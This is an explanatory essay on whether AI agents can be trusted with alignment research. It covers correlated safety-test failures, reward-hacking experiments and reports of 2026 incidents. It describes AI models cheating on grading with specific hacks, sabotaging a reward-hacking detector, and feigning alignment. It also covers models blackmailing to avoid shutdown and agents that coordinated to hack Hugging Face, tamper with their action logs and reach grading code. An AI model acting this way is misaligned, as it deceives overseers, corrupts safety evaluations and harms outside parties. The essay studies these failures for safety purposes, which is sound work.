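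In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper and was until recently the institute's chief scientist, compared this to the board game Go. A program that trains only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Human peer review also rewards work that gets past reviewers, but people's training depends on it far less than an AI's does.

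AIs can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers could easily fix this if they noticed it. But models can also pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so they could recognize a test from details that no human would check.

Eventually, the arguments may be beyond human understanding. A method for making superintelligence safe might depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than any person could read. Reviewers then couldn't tell whether the argument was correct. Even before that, agents could write so much that reviewers have to hurry. If agents also start designing the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

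Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect these problems but report no experiment comparing human and AI errors. They cite developers' tests with impossible coding problems as evidence that current models do worse on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But these models were misbehaving, and the developers caught them, so the figures are weak evidence about the mistakes of an AI that is trying to get things right. Africa and Nguyen reviewed agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues and easily found serious faults.

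The Institute's researchers suggest some experiments that would help. Non-experts could review, with and without AI assistance, work that experts can grade. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them. This would at least show what reviewers tend to miss, although hidden errors aren't the same as honest ones.

### Five tests with one blind spot

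A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose a company believes there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. It runs five tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and never flags a safe one. The model passes all five.

If the tests miss for unrelated reasons, a dangerous model has a 0.3⁵, or 0.243%, chance of passing them all. The remaining risk is the chance that the model is dangerous and passes, divided by the total chance that it passes:

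(0.2 × 0.00243) / (0.2 × 0.00243 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06%

Now suppose that all five tests rely on the same assumption, and that there is a 20% chance that this hides the danger from all of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a formula for this that engineers use when backup components can fail from a common cause. If γ is the chance of the shared failure, q is the chance that a test otherwise misses, and k is the number of tests, then:

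chance that all miss = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Here γ is 20%, so q must be 12.5% to keep each test's miss rate at 30%. The chance that all five tests miss is just over 20%, and the remaining risk is about 4.8%, nearly 80 times as high as before. Someone who examined the tests one at a time would see no difference between the two cases.

More tests of the same kind would hardly help. The risk is 5.0% after two passes and would still be about 4.8% after a hundred. Adding one test that also misses 30% of the time, but doesn't share the blind spot, would reduce the risk to 1.5%. The exact figures depend on the invented 20%, but a much smaller chance of a shared blind spot still matters. At 5%, five passes leave a risk of about 1.3%, some 20 times the figure for independent tests.

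Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. Similarly, if an agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. A company could avoid combining so many studies by having an agent pick out the few that matter most, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice.

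Ignoring correlation can also make an assessment too pessimistic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses arguments in which every claim has to be true. If ten claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the argument has a 35% chance of holding. If the claims are either all true or all false, it has a 90% chance. Ignoring correlation makes people overconfident when they count on one test to catch what another misses.

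### How often AIs make the same mistakes

People can also make the same mistakes when they work separately. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The question is therefore whether AIs' errors are even more alike than people's.

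*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human figures come from earlier research on different questions, and Spiro's measure can exaggerate similarity. For example, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no worrying bias.

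Other studies measure shared mistakes more directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. They did so more often when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for accuracy and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, a trend that harder questions did little to explain.

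None of these studies tested current models on alignment research, where shared errors could be more or less common. Still, they make it risky to count several AI reviewers as independent opinions. In a study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. A company can benefit from using another developer's model as a reviewer, but probably much less than the number of reviewers suggests.

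### Training AIs for work that nobody can grade

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-check tasks reliably before anyone depends on them. Human graders' approval is too poor a guide for this, so the paper considers two other approaches.

Developers could train agents on something that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to work they can't grade, much as Clymer proposed. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then use what it learned to design a better one. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent could become very good at predicting results that have little to do with honesty. People would also need the judgement they lacked in the first place to check whether the skill had carried over, as they would with Anthropic's idea of training agents to judge research plans. A good theory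 of how models generalise would solve this problem, but Pachocki doubts that anyone will have one soon.

Irving's experience makes him wary. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. They then taught it to write poetry. It still behaved well when answering questions, but it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that more capable models would be less likely to make this mistake. Irving thought this might be true, but that people were relying on it too heavily.

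The other approach is to use AIs to help people judge the work. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides, and a human judge may need to settle only the one step on which they disagree. This could make a hard question easier, but experts could still reasonably disagree about some steps, such as how much an experiment on a small model shows about a far more capable one. Existing methods also rely on the answers to the separate steps being easy to combine. That may be true of a logical proof, but a safety assessment has to combine many correlated probabilities.

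Debate can also fail when one side is honest. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could say there must be a mistake, but the other would ask where it was. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other methods of AI-assisted oversight could have the same problem.

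The paper suggests reducing the amount people have to check by having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. These studies would score well if another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. But if the original papers all contained the same mistake, the best-scoring studies would reproduce it.

Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because difficulties with it also hold back other valuable kinds of automation. But he warns that the solutions could arrive too late for alignment research.

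Bowkis and colleagues still think automated alignment research could succeed. Irving and his co-author Jacob Pfau went on to help found Resolution, which plans to automate much of its work. The organisation says automated alignment is possible, "if not necessarily in time". It hopes to combine mathematical theory with experiments, so that each can catch errors the other misses. This would be like adding a test without the blind spot that the five tests share. But the theory will describe simplified models of AI, and if a simplification leaves out something important, an experiment based on the same simplification could miss it too.

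### Why not just test the finished AI?

*Automation collapse* (2024), by Irving and his co-authors, answers the suggestion that humans could ignore the research and test the AI that comes out of it. The paper distinguishes three ways to automate the search for a safe training method. In the first, humans design the method and AIs fill in the details. In the second, AIs invent the method and humans judge it by experiments on the resulting models. In the third, AIs invent the method and humans check the reasoning behind it as well as the results.

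Humans who rely on experiments instead of understanding the method still need a reason to believe that a dangerous model would fail those experiments, even after an AI has tried many methods and kept whichever passed. Explaining this is as hard as explaining why a human-designed method is safe. The second approach therefore reduces to the first, because AIs do the searching but humans still have to justify the result. If humans check the AIs' reasoning instead, they again have to judge arguments that may be too hard for them.

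Anthropic's August experiment used the second approach, but so little was at stake that nobody needed a complete explanation of why the tests were sufficient. The argument in *Automation collapse* is about the much greater confidence people would want before building a dangerous system. Companies don't have that confidence in their human-designed methods either, which is a reason to worry about them too.

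Irving and his co-authors also recommend looking for a simpler version of any automated plan. For example, humans might train one AI to attack another in a fixed way, instead of letting an agent do whatever research it likes to expose a model's faults. The simpler version could use weaker AIs and would give humans less to understand.

### What good behaviour would and wouldn't fix

Suppose an AI writes the assessment based on the five tests. If it knows that the tests share an assumption, but reports a risk of 0.06% because the company will like that number, it is behaving badly. An honest AI with the same knowledge would report 4.8%. But an AI that hasn't noticed the shared assumption could report 0.06% in good faith. In both cases, the company would see 0.06% and make the same decision. Training an AI to be honest fixes the first problem, but the second requires better judgement or a test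 that doesn't depend on the assumption.

Good behaviour should remove many of the errors that training encourages because they score well. An AI that works in good faith wouldn't leave out a failed experiment or choose a narrow test because the model being tested is sure to pass it. It would also tell reviewers about weaknesses they might have missed. But flawed grading can affect an AI's beliefs as well as its reports. If graders overrate a popular kind of safety test, an AI trained on their judgements may sincerely overrate it too.

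The file name "scheming_test.py" is a different sort of error, because the agent hid nothing and honesty wouldn't have prevented it. A diligent agent might have found it by checking whether the model could detect that it was being tested, but only if the agent understood that file names could matter.

When humans can't follow an argument, an honest AI could say how confident it is and warn them that they are taking its word for it. This is better than false reassurance, but the argument could still be wrong. Barnes's experiments suggest that adding a second honest AI may not help, because it may not be able to find the flaw either.

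Good behaviour also does little to prevent shared errors. Two copies of an honest model have the same blind spots, so their agreement adds little evidence. They can still tell people about any assumptions they know they share, and suggest tests that don't depend on those assumptions.

So Clymer's condition that AIs work earnestly isn't enough for a safe handover. The condition is still worth insisting on, because reviewers have a better chance of finding the remaining mistakes if the AI isn't also making its work look better than it is. Irving says that a model close enough to behaving well may also help train its successors to behave even better, but that nobody knows whether this will work or how close the model would need to be.

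Even an AI that understands the problem perfectly may only be able to report that it can't tell whether its successor is safe. That would prevent a false safety assessment, but a company could still release the successor, the objection Demski could not fully answer.

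## Training experiments on whether cheating spreads to sabotage of safety research

An AI can write a false safety assessment by mistake, or a misleading one to look successful. An AI that wanted safety research to fail would be worse, because it would put its errors where they did the most damage. Greenblatt saw no sign that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 wanted this. But companies still train models on tasks that sometimes reward cheating, and since 2025 several groups have tested whether a model that learns to cheat on such tasks becomes willing to do worse things elsewhere.

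There was already reason to suspect that cheating might spread in this way. Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained models on examples of insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model in one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley's models had learned from examples the researchers chose. It was less clear whether reinforcement learning could have the same effect if a model discovered for itself that cheating increases its reward.

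### Anthropic's experiment with real training tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and told it about some reward hacks either by training it further on invented documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models, choosing tasks on which the hacks worked.

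There were three hacks. A program could exit with a code that means "success" before any test could fail. It could return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Or it could add a file that made the testing software report every test as passed.

The model learned to hack, as expected. At the same point in training, it also got worse on every test the researchers ran for other misbehaviour, although the training had never rewarded that behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding its actual goals.

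In the test most relevant to automated alignment research, the researchers used Claude Code to have the model work on the code of a safety research project. One task was to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, the model deliberately tried to make the tool worse. On average, its tools were only 65% as effective as those from a model that hadn't learned to hack. A model that cheats would benefit from a poor cheating detector, but nothing in its training had rewarded it for thinking that far ahead. Sabotage like this could lead to indirect takeover, because a company would use the weakened detector on later models.

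MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with files and tools. Alignment research is agent work, so a company that tested this model only in chats would have approved it for the job it was sabotaging.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from hacking, making the safety training more varied so that it covered more than chats, and telling the model during training that hacking was fine.

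### Why permission to cheat might stop the spread

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in the training prompt, for example, that the only aim is to make the grading program report a pass. The model still hacks and scores well for it, but in Anthropic's experiment, the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

The usual explanation is that training strengthens whatever led the model to score well. If the prompt asks for an honest solution and the model scores well by cheating, the trait strengthened could be a general willingness to break rules, which would also affect its behaviour elsewhere. If the prompt allows the hack, an obedient model would use it too, so training is less likely to make the model disobedient. People similarly distinguish lying from bluffing at poker, where the rules allow it.

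Later work at Anthropic found a corresponding effect in the opposite direction. Training a model on examples of good behaviour improved its behaviour more when each example followed a prompt telling the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals. The model then had to learn to behave well despite its instructions.

One weakness of inoculation as a way to prepare an automated researcher is that it doesn't stop the hacking. A model that cheats because it thinks cheating is allowed may not be trying to sabotage anyone, but its research is still wrong.

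Second, the bad behaviour may remain after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with a prompt calling them malicious and evil. They later behaved normally with ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back fairly easily. Prompts saying that the model wrote insecure code, or even *secure* code, also brought it back to some degree. So the training had tied the behaviour to certain cues, some of them innocent. An automated alignment researcher would spend much of its time writing code and reading about malicious AIs, so it could meet such cues every day.

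### Attempts to reproduce the result

Anthropic's training tasks and models are private, so other groups have had to build their own versions. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models, two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. They used programming contest problems and the same three hacks. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them, even though the prompt also told them not to. When the models had only read documents about the hacks, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models didn't.

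The cheating spread much less consistently than in Anthropic's models. In one run, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials of one test, but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of trials on any other. A comparison model, trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, had also come to misbehave more, so hacking can't explain all of the misbehaviour. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this, and it suggests that part of the effect may come from exposure to text about cheating.

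The results for inoculation were also unclear. On two of the tests, the model misbehaved most after training with prompts that permitted hacking, the opposite of what Anthropic found. But the rates were low on every test except the one about framing a colleague, and the margins of error were fairly wide.

A team mentored by Greenblatt left out the documents and gave its models no hints. It trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on a wide range of programming tasks that could be hacked in many ways. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. On one set of tasks, the team included many tests that the model couldn't overwrite. GPT-OSS got around them by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

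The models also cheated on new tasks, but this did not lead to wider misbehaviour. Both scored about zero on Anthropic's tests for it, which include sabotage, except that Kimi sometimes tampered with its monitoring, as it had before the training. The team also tried the opposite of inoculation, telling the models during training that reward hacking was evil and unacceptable. The models hacked less for a short time, then resumed, and still did nothing worse. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the team trained them on insecure code, so they were not immune to misalignment.

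The team's best guess is that its models learned a collection of tricks and only a slight drive to use them. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. This guess is close to Greenblatt's account of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in which separate habits together look like a motive.

Nobody yet knows why the results differ so much. Claude may have a more consistent character than the open models, so that a change in one situation affects all the others. The documents may teach a model to think of reward hacking as something villains do. The internet may also now contain many accounts of coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so a newer model that starts cheating may come to resemble one of them instead of an evil machine. Failed attempts are also less likely to appear in public. One researcher who discussed the results said that several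 groups had privately tried to produce the effect and failed, some before Anthropic published.

There is therefore good evidence that cheating spreads to similar tasks. Anthropic has also seen this in its production models, where a model that had earned rewards by guessing passwords later guessed them elsewhere. There is much less evidence that cheating leads to sabotage of safety research. Such sabotage occurred in one company's models, under conditions the company set up to make hacking likely, and nobody has reproduced it reliably.

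### Whether good behaviour spreads

If bad habits can spread from a few programming tasks, perhaps good ones can too. Developers depend on good habits spreading because they can't write a training example for every situation an automated researcher will face.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional emergencies, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, framed someone for a crime or sabotaged research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests of this kind.

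The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it was about 1%.

A different kind of example worked just as well with only 3 million tokens of data instead of 85 million. In these conversations, a *user* faced the ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and behave. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

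The two approaches differed more on a broader audit that resembled neither set of examples. Training on the test-like scenarios brought no general improvement there, while the model trained to give advice did best overall. Something similar had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

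They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The stories contained no blackmail, yet the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage consisted of exercises in avoiding harm, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. The result therefore doesn't show whether good character would survive months of tasks that reward cheating.

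### Teaching good behaviour from the start

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, during pretraining. They trained small language models from scratch and varied only what the models read about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 questions describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor. It can build a successor that shares the developers' goals, or one that appears aligned to evaluators but is secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

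The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. For a second model, the researchers added invented documents about AIs choosing well, which made up about 1% of its training text, and the rate fell to 9%. Most of the documents' topics came from the test questions, but the second model did equally well on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, choosing badly 6% of the time compared with 40% for the ordinary model. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rate on the main questions to 31%. After standard post-training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time and the second model 9%.

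Training on text about good AIs made these models choose better answers, but choosing an answer is much easier than behaving well through days of work, and the models were too small to work as agents at all. More importantly here, Tice and colleagues found that, at least in small models, this training didn't protect against emergent misalignment. Later training on narrowly unsafe data still led to broader bad behavior.

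OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward good traits, including truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in realistic scenarios, and saw improvements on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also became better at resisting prompts meant to give it a bad character. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

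Chen and colleagues reported that the fixes Anthropic's agents found for ten known faults also worked on hidden benchmarks and larger models. But each test measured the fault that the fix was meant to remove. A fix for sycophancy that still works in a longer conversation is useful, though it is little evidence of whether the model will admit that an experiment failed.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings and investigates misbehaviour in the company's latest models. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are several generations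 older.

### Faults that training leaves alone and faults that it rewards

The encouraging results mostly concern a different kind of fault from the ones Greenblatt described. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 had blackmailed people mainly because nearly all of its safety training had been in chats without tools, rather than because its training had rewarded something similar. When it met a dramatic situation as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Training in good character can correct this kind of fault because no other part of the training works against it.

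Models probably learn to oversell results and skip work because training rewards it. If graders reward a report that hides a missing experiment, each reward works against the model's training in honesty. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that encourage it. Developers would also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution, which is hardest for tasks that are difficult to check.

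This affects how much a company can learn from its tests. Suppose a new model never resorts to blackmail, passes a broad audit and gives excellent advice on research ethics. These results show that its training worked in the situations tested. They are good evidence about how it would behave on a long alignment project only if the training carries over. Unlike the tests, the project involves tools, lasts for days and includes many steps that nobody can grade, and these differences have caused trouble before. The model that sabotaged the detector in Anthropic's experiment had also behaved well in chats.

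Tests on real research tasks would be more informative, but they may be getting harder to interpret. MacDiarmid and colleagues could call the model's sabotage deliberate partly because they could read its reasoning. Without readable reasoning, it is hard to tell a deliberately weakened detector from a badly written one. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

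### How close the experiments are to ordinary training

If cheating does spread to sabotage, each faulty task a company leaves in its training could make later models more dangerous. Fixing such tasks would then improve safety even where the cheating itself does no harm. How seriously to take this risk depends on how closely the experiments resemble the way companies train their models.

Anthropic's set-up exaggerated the danger in several ways. The researchers chose tasks they knew could be hacked and made sure the model had the information it needed to hack them. The model had also received little training in good conduct beforehand. A company that saw a model cheat so often would normally fix the tasks. Anthropic's recent models have also often tried to cheat in training without showing nearly as much hostility.

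In other ways, ordinary training may be worse. It lasts much longer and covers far more kinds of task, and developers don't know about some of the loopholes, as Anthropic found when it checked its computer-use tasks. Models can also learn about reward hacking from the many descriptions of it on the internet, without invented documents. In the experiment Greenblatt mentored, GPT-OSS discovered hacks that nobody had described to it, although the team had arranged the training tasks to encourage exploration.

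None of these experiments trained a model on conceptual alignment research, which is the work that matters most here. The tasks were nearly all programming problems with automatic tests, where a hack is clear-cut and a model may well recognise it as cheating. In a conceptual research task with a lenient grader, a model could earn a high score by leaving out an awkward result, without doing anything described as a hack in its training data. This habit might be less likely to lead to sabotage, because the model wouldn't learn to see itself as a cheat. Inoculation would also be harder to apply, because developers can't give permission for a shortcut they haven't recognised.

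## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents sought their own scoring rules

The training experiments did not show whether a habit of cheating would lead to serious harm outside an experiment. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Most of them seem to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

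The best source on the agents' motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR published the report in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well AIs can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve secret data, called a flag. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag in any other way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do.

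Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness gave no route to the flag. The benchmark's creators put the share at 30–40%. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from one shared service. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task realised that others could read what it left there and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. About 1,200 eventually joined and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

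The agents also quickly worked out the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it. Their mistake was reasonable, because the benchmark's published code does penalise such answers, as a commenter pointed out on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post about the findings.

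### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login details and shared them. Once the attack was under way the next day, over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in. They reached Hugging Face's internal systems and private data. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR couldn't determine.

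METR used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 expressed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. When the AI chose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

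OpenAI had first explained the attack differently, saying on 21 July that its models were after the test solutions, as iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* recounts. Its August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for automated research because an agent that understands the scorer could make many different failures look like successes, while a stolen answer helps it cheat on only one task.

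### How the agents came to cooperate

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, OpenAI had provided a tool for working together. When the tool was switched off, some agents had learned to improvise their own communication channels, and training had reinforced this. Looking back, OpenAI found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the model's training runs.

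In July, an agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Most were about making cheats look legitimate to the scorer. Other agents passed their notes to successors when their runs were ending, and the group developed rules for vetoing risky actions.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Agents that had already seen their flags expected the scorer to fail them, so others urged them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something. One agreed although it had most of its budget left, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work. This doesn't fit a fitness-seeking motive limited to an agent's own score, though the group still aimed to beat the scorer.

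### What the agents wrote about their aims

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it thought this would manipulate a real person, though it had also found the login details used to start the attack.

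METR found no agent that warned a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting the problem wasn't their task, or saw no easy way to do it. At least a fifth of the agents wanted to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. They said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and they very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Agents planning to escape human control would have had more reason to worry about OpenAI's staff.

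This evidence depends heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked. OpenAI's Pachocki has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any, so they were already doing safety research that people couldn't fully check.

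OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions without saying so. Some LessWrong commenters thought OpenAI still had too much control for the investigation to count as independent.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed |
|---|---|
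| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board; the on-call staff advised that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After heavy agent activity crashed the shared service, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
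| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the attackers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert showed OpenAI unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over the shared service. Staff had seen the earlier message boards, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood their significance. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

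### The agents that reached OpenAI's grading code

The alert on 19 July concerned a separate event. In a statement that Mowshowitz quoted in November, OpenAI said that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as the upcoming Astra, regained administrator access that day using material that earlier agents had left behind.

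This event is more relevant to indirect takeover than the attack on Hugging Face is. An AI that controls evaluation settings could change what developers believe about a model, and if it could also change the grading used in training, it could affect how later models behave. But METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, so there is much less evidence about what these agents wanted.

### Anthropic's four incidents

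Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

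In July, Anthropic called three of these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated, but it later changed its view. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

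Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to evade oversight. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude model had worked alone. One of Anthropic's new monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk.

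Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. METR's counts of motives have the same weakness. But the actions of OpenAI's agents also suggest that they cared about the scorer. They spent days trying to fool it, and some sacrificed their own runs to learn how it worked.

### Were these just badly contained tests?

A more reassuring reading is that these were containment failures. In these tests, the companies asked models to hack, removed the usual safeguards and failed to isolate them. OpenAI calls its case an "outlier scenario". In later tests, it found that models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. One LessWrong commenter wanted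 OpenAI to retire ExploitGym, because an agent given an impossible task can expect to score zero unless it cheats.

Better containment would have prevented the damage but not removed the agents' willingness to cause it. That willingness had also appeared outside hacking tests. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task tried to break through its internet restrictions because it couldn't open some linked files. A few days later, another agent left a note asking others for a protein database file it couldn't reach. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded an agent for breaking into the place where a reference program was stored and copying the answer.

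Automated alignment researchers might also work for days in large groups, and some of their problems might have no solution. They would have less reason to hack than agents in a hacking test, so we can't use the July figures to estimate how often they would misbehave. But the incident shows that an interest in scores can lead AIs to tamper with the systems that developers use to measure and train them. Nothing published so far suggests that the agents had a long-term plan to gain power, although METR's terms excluded the question of whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

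### What OpenAI changed

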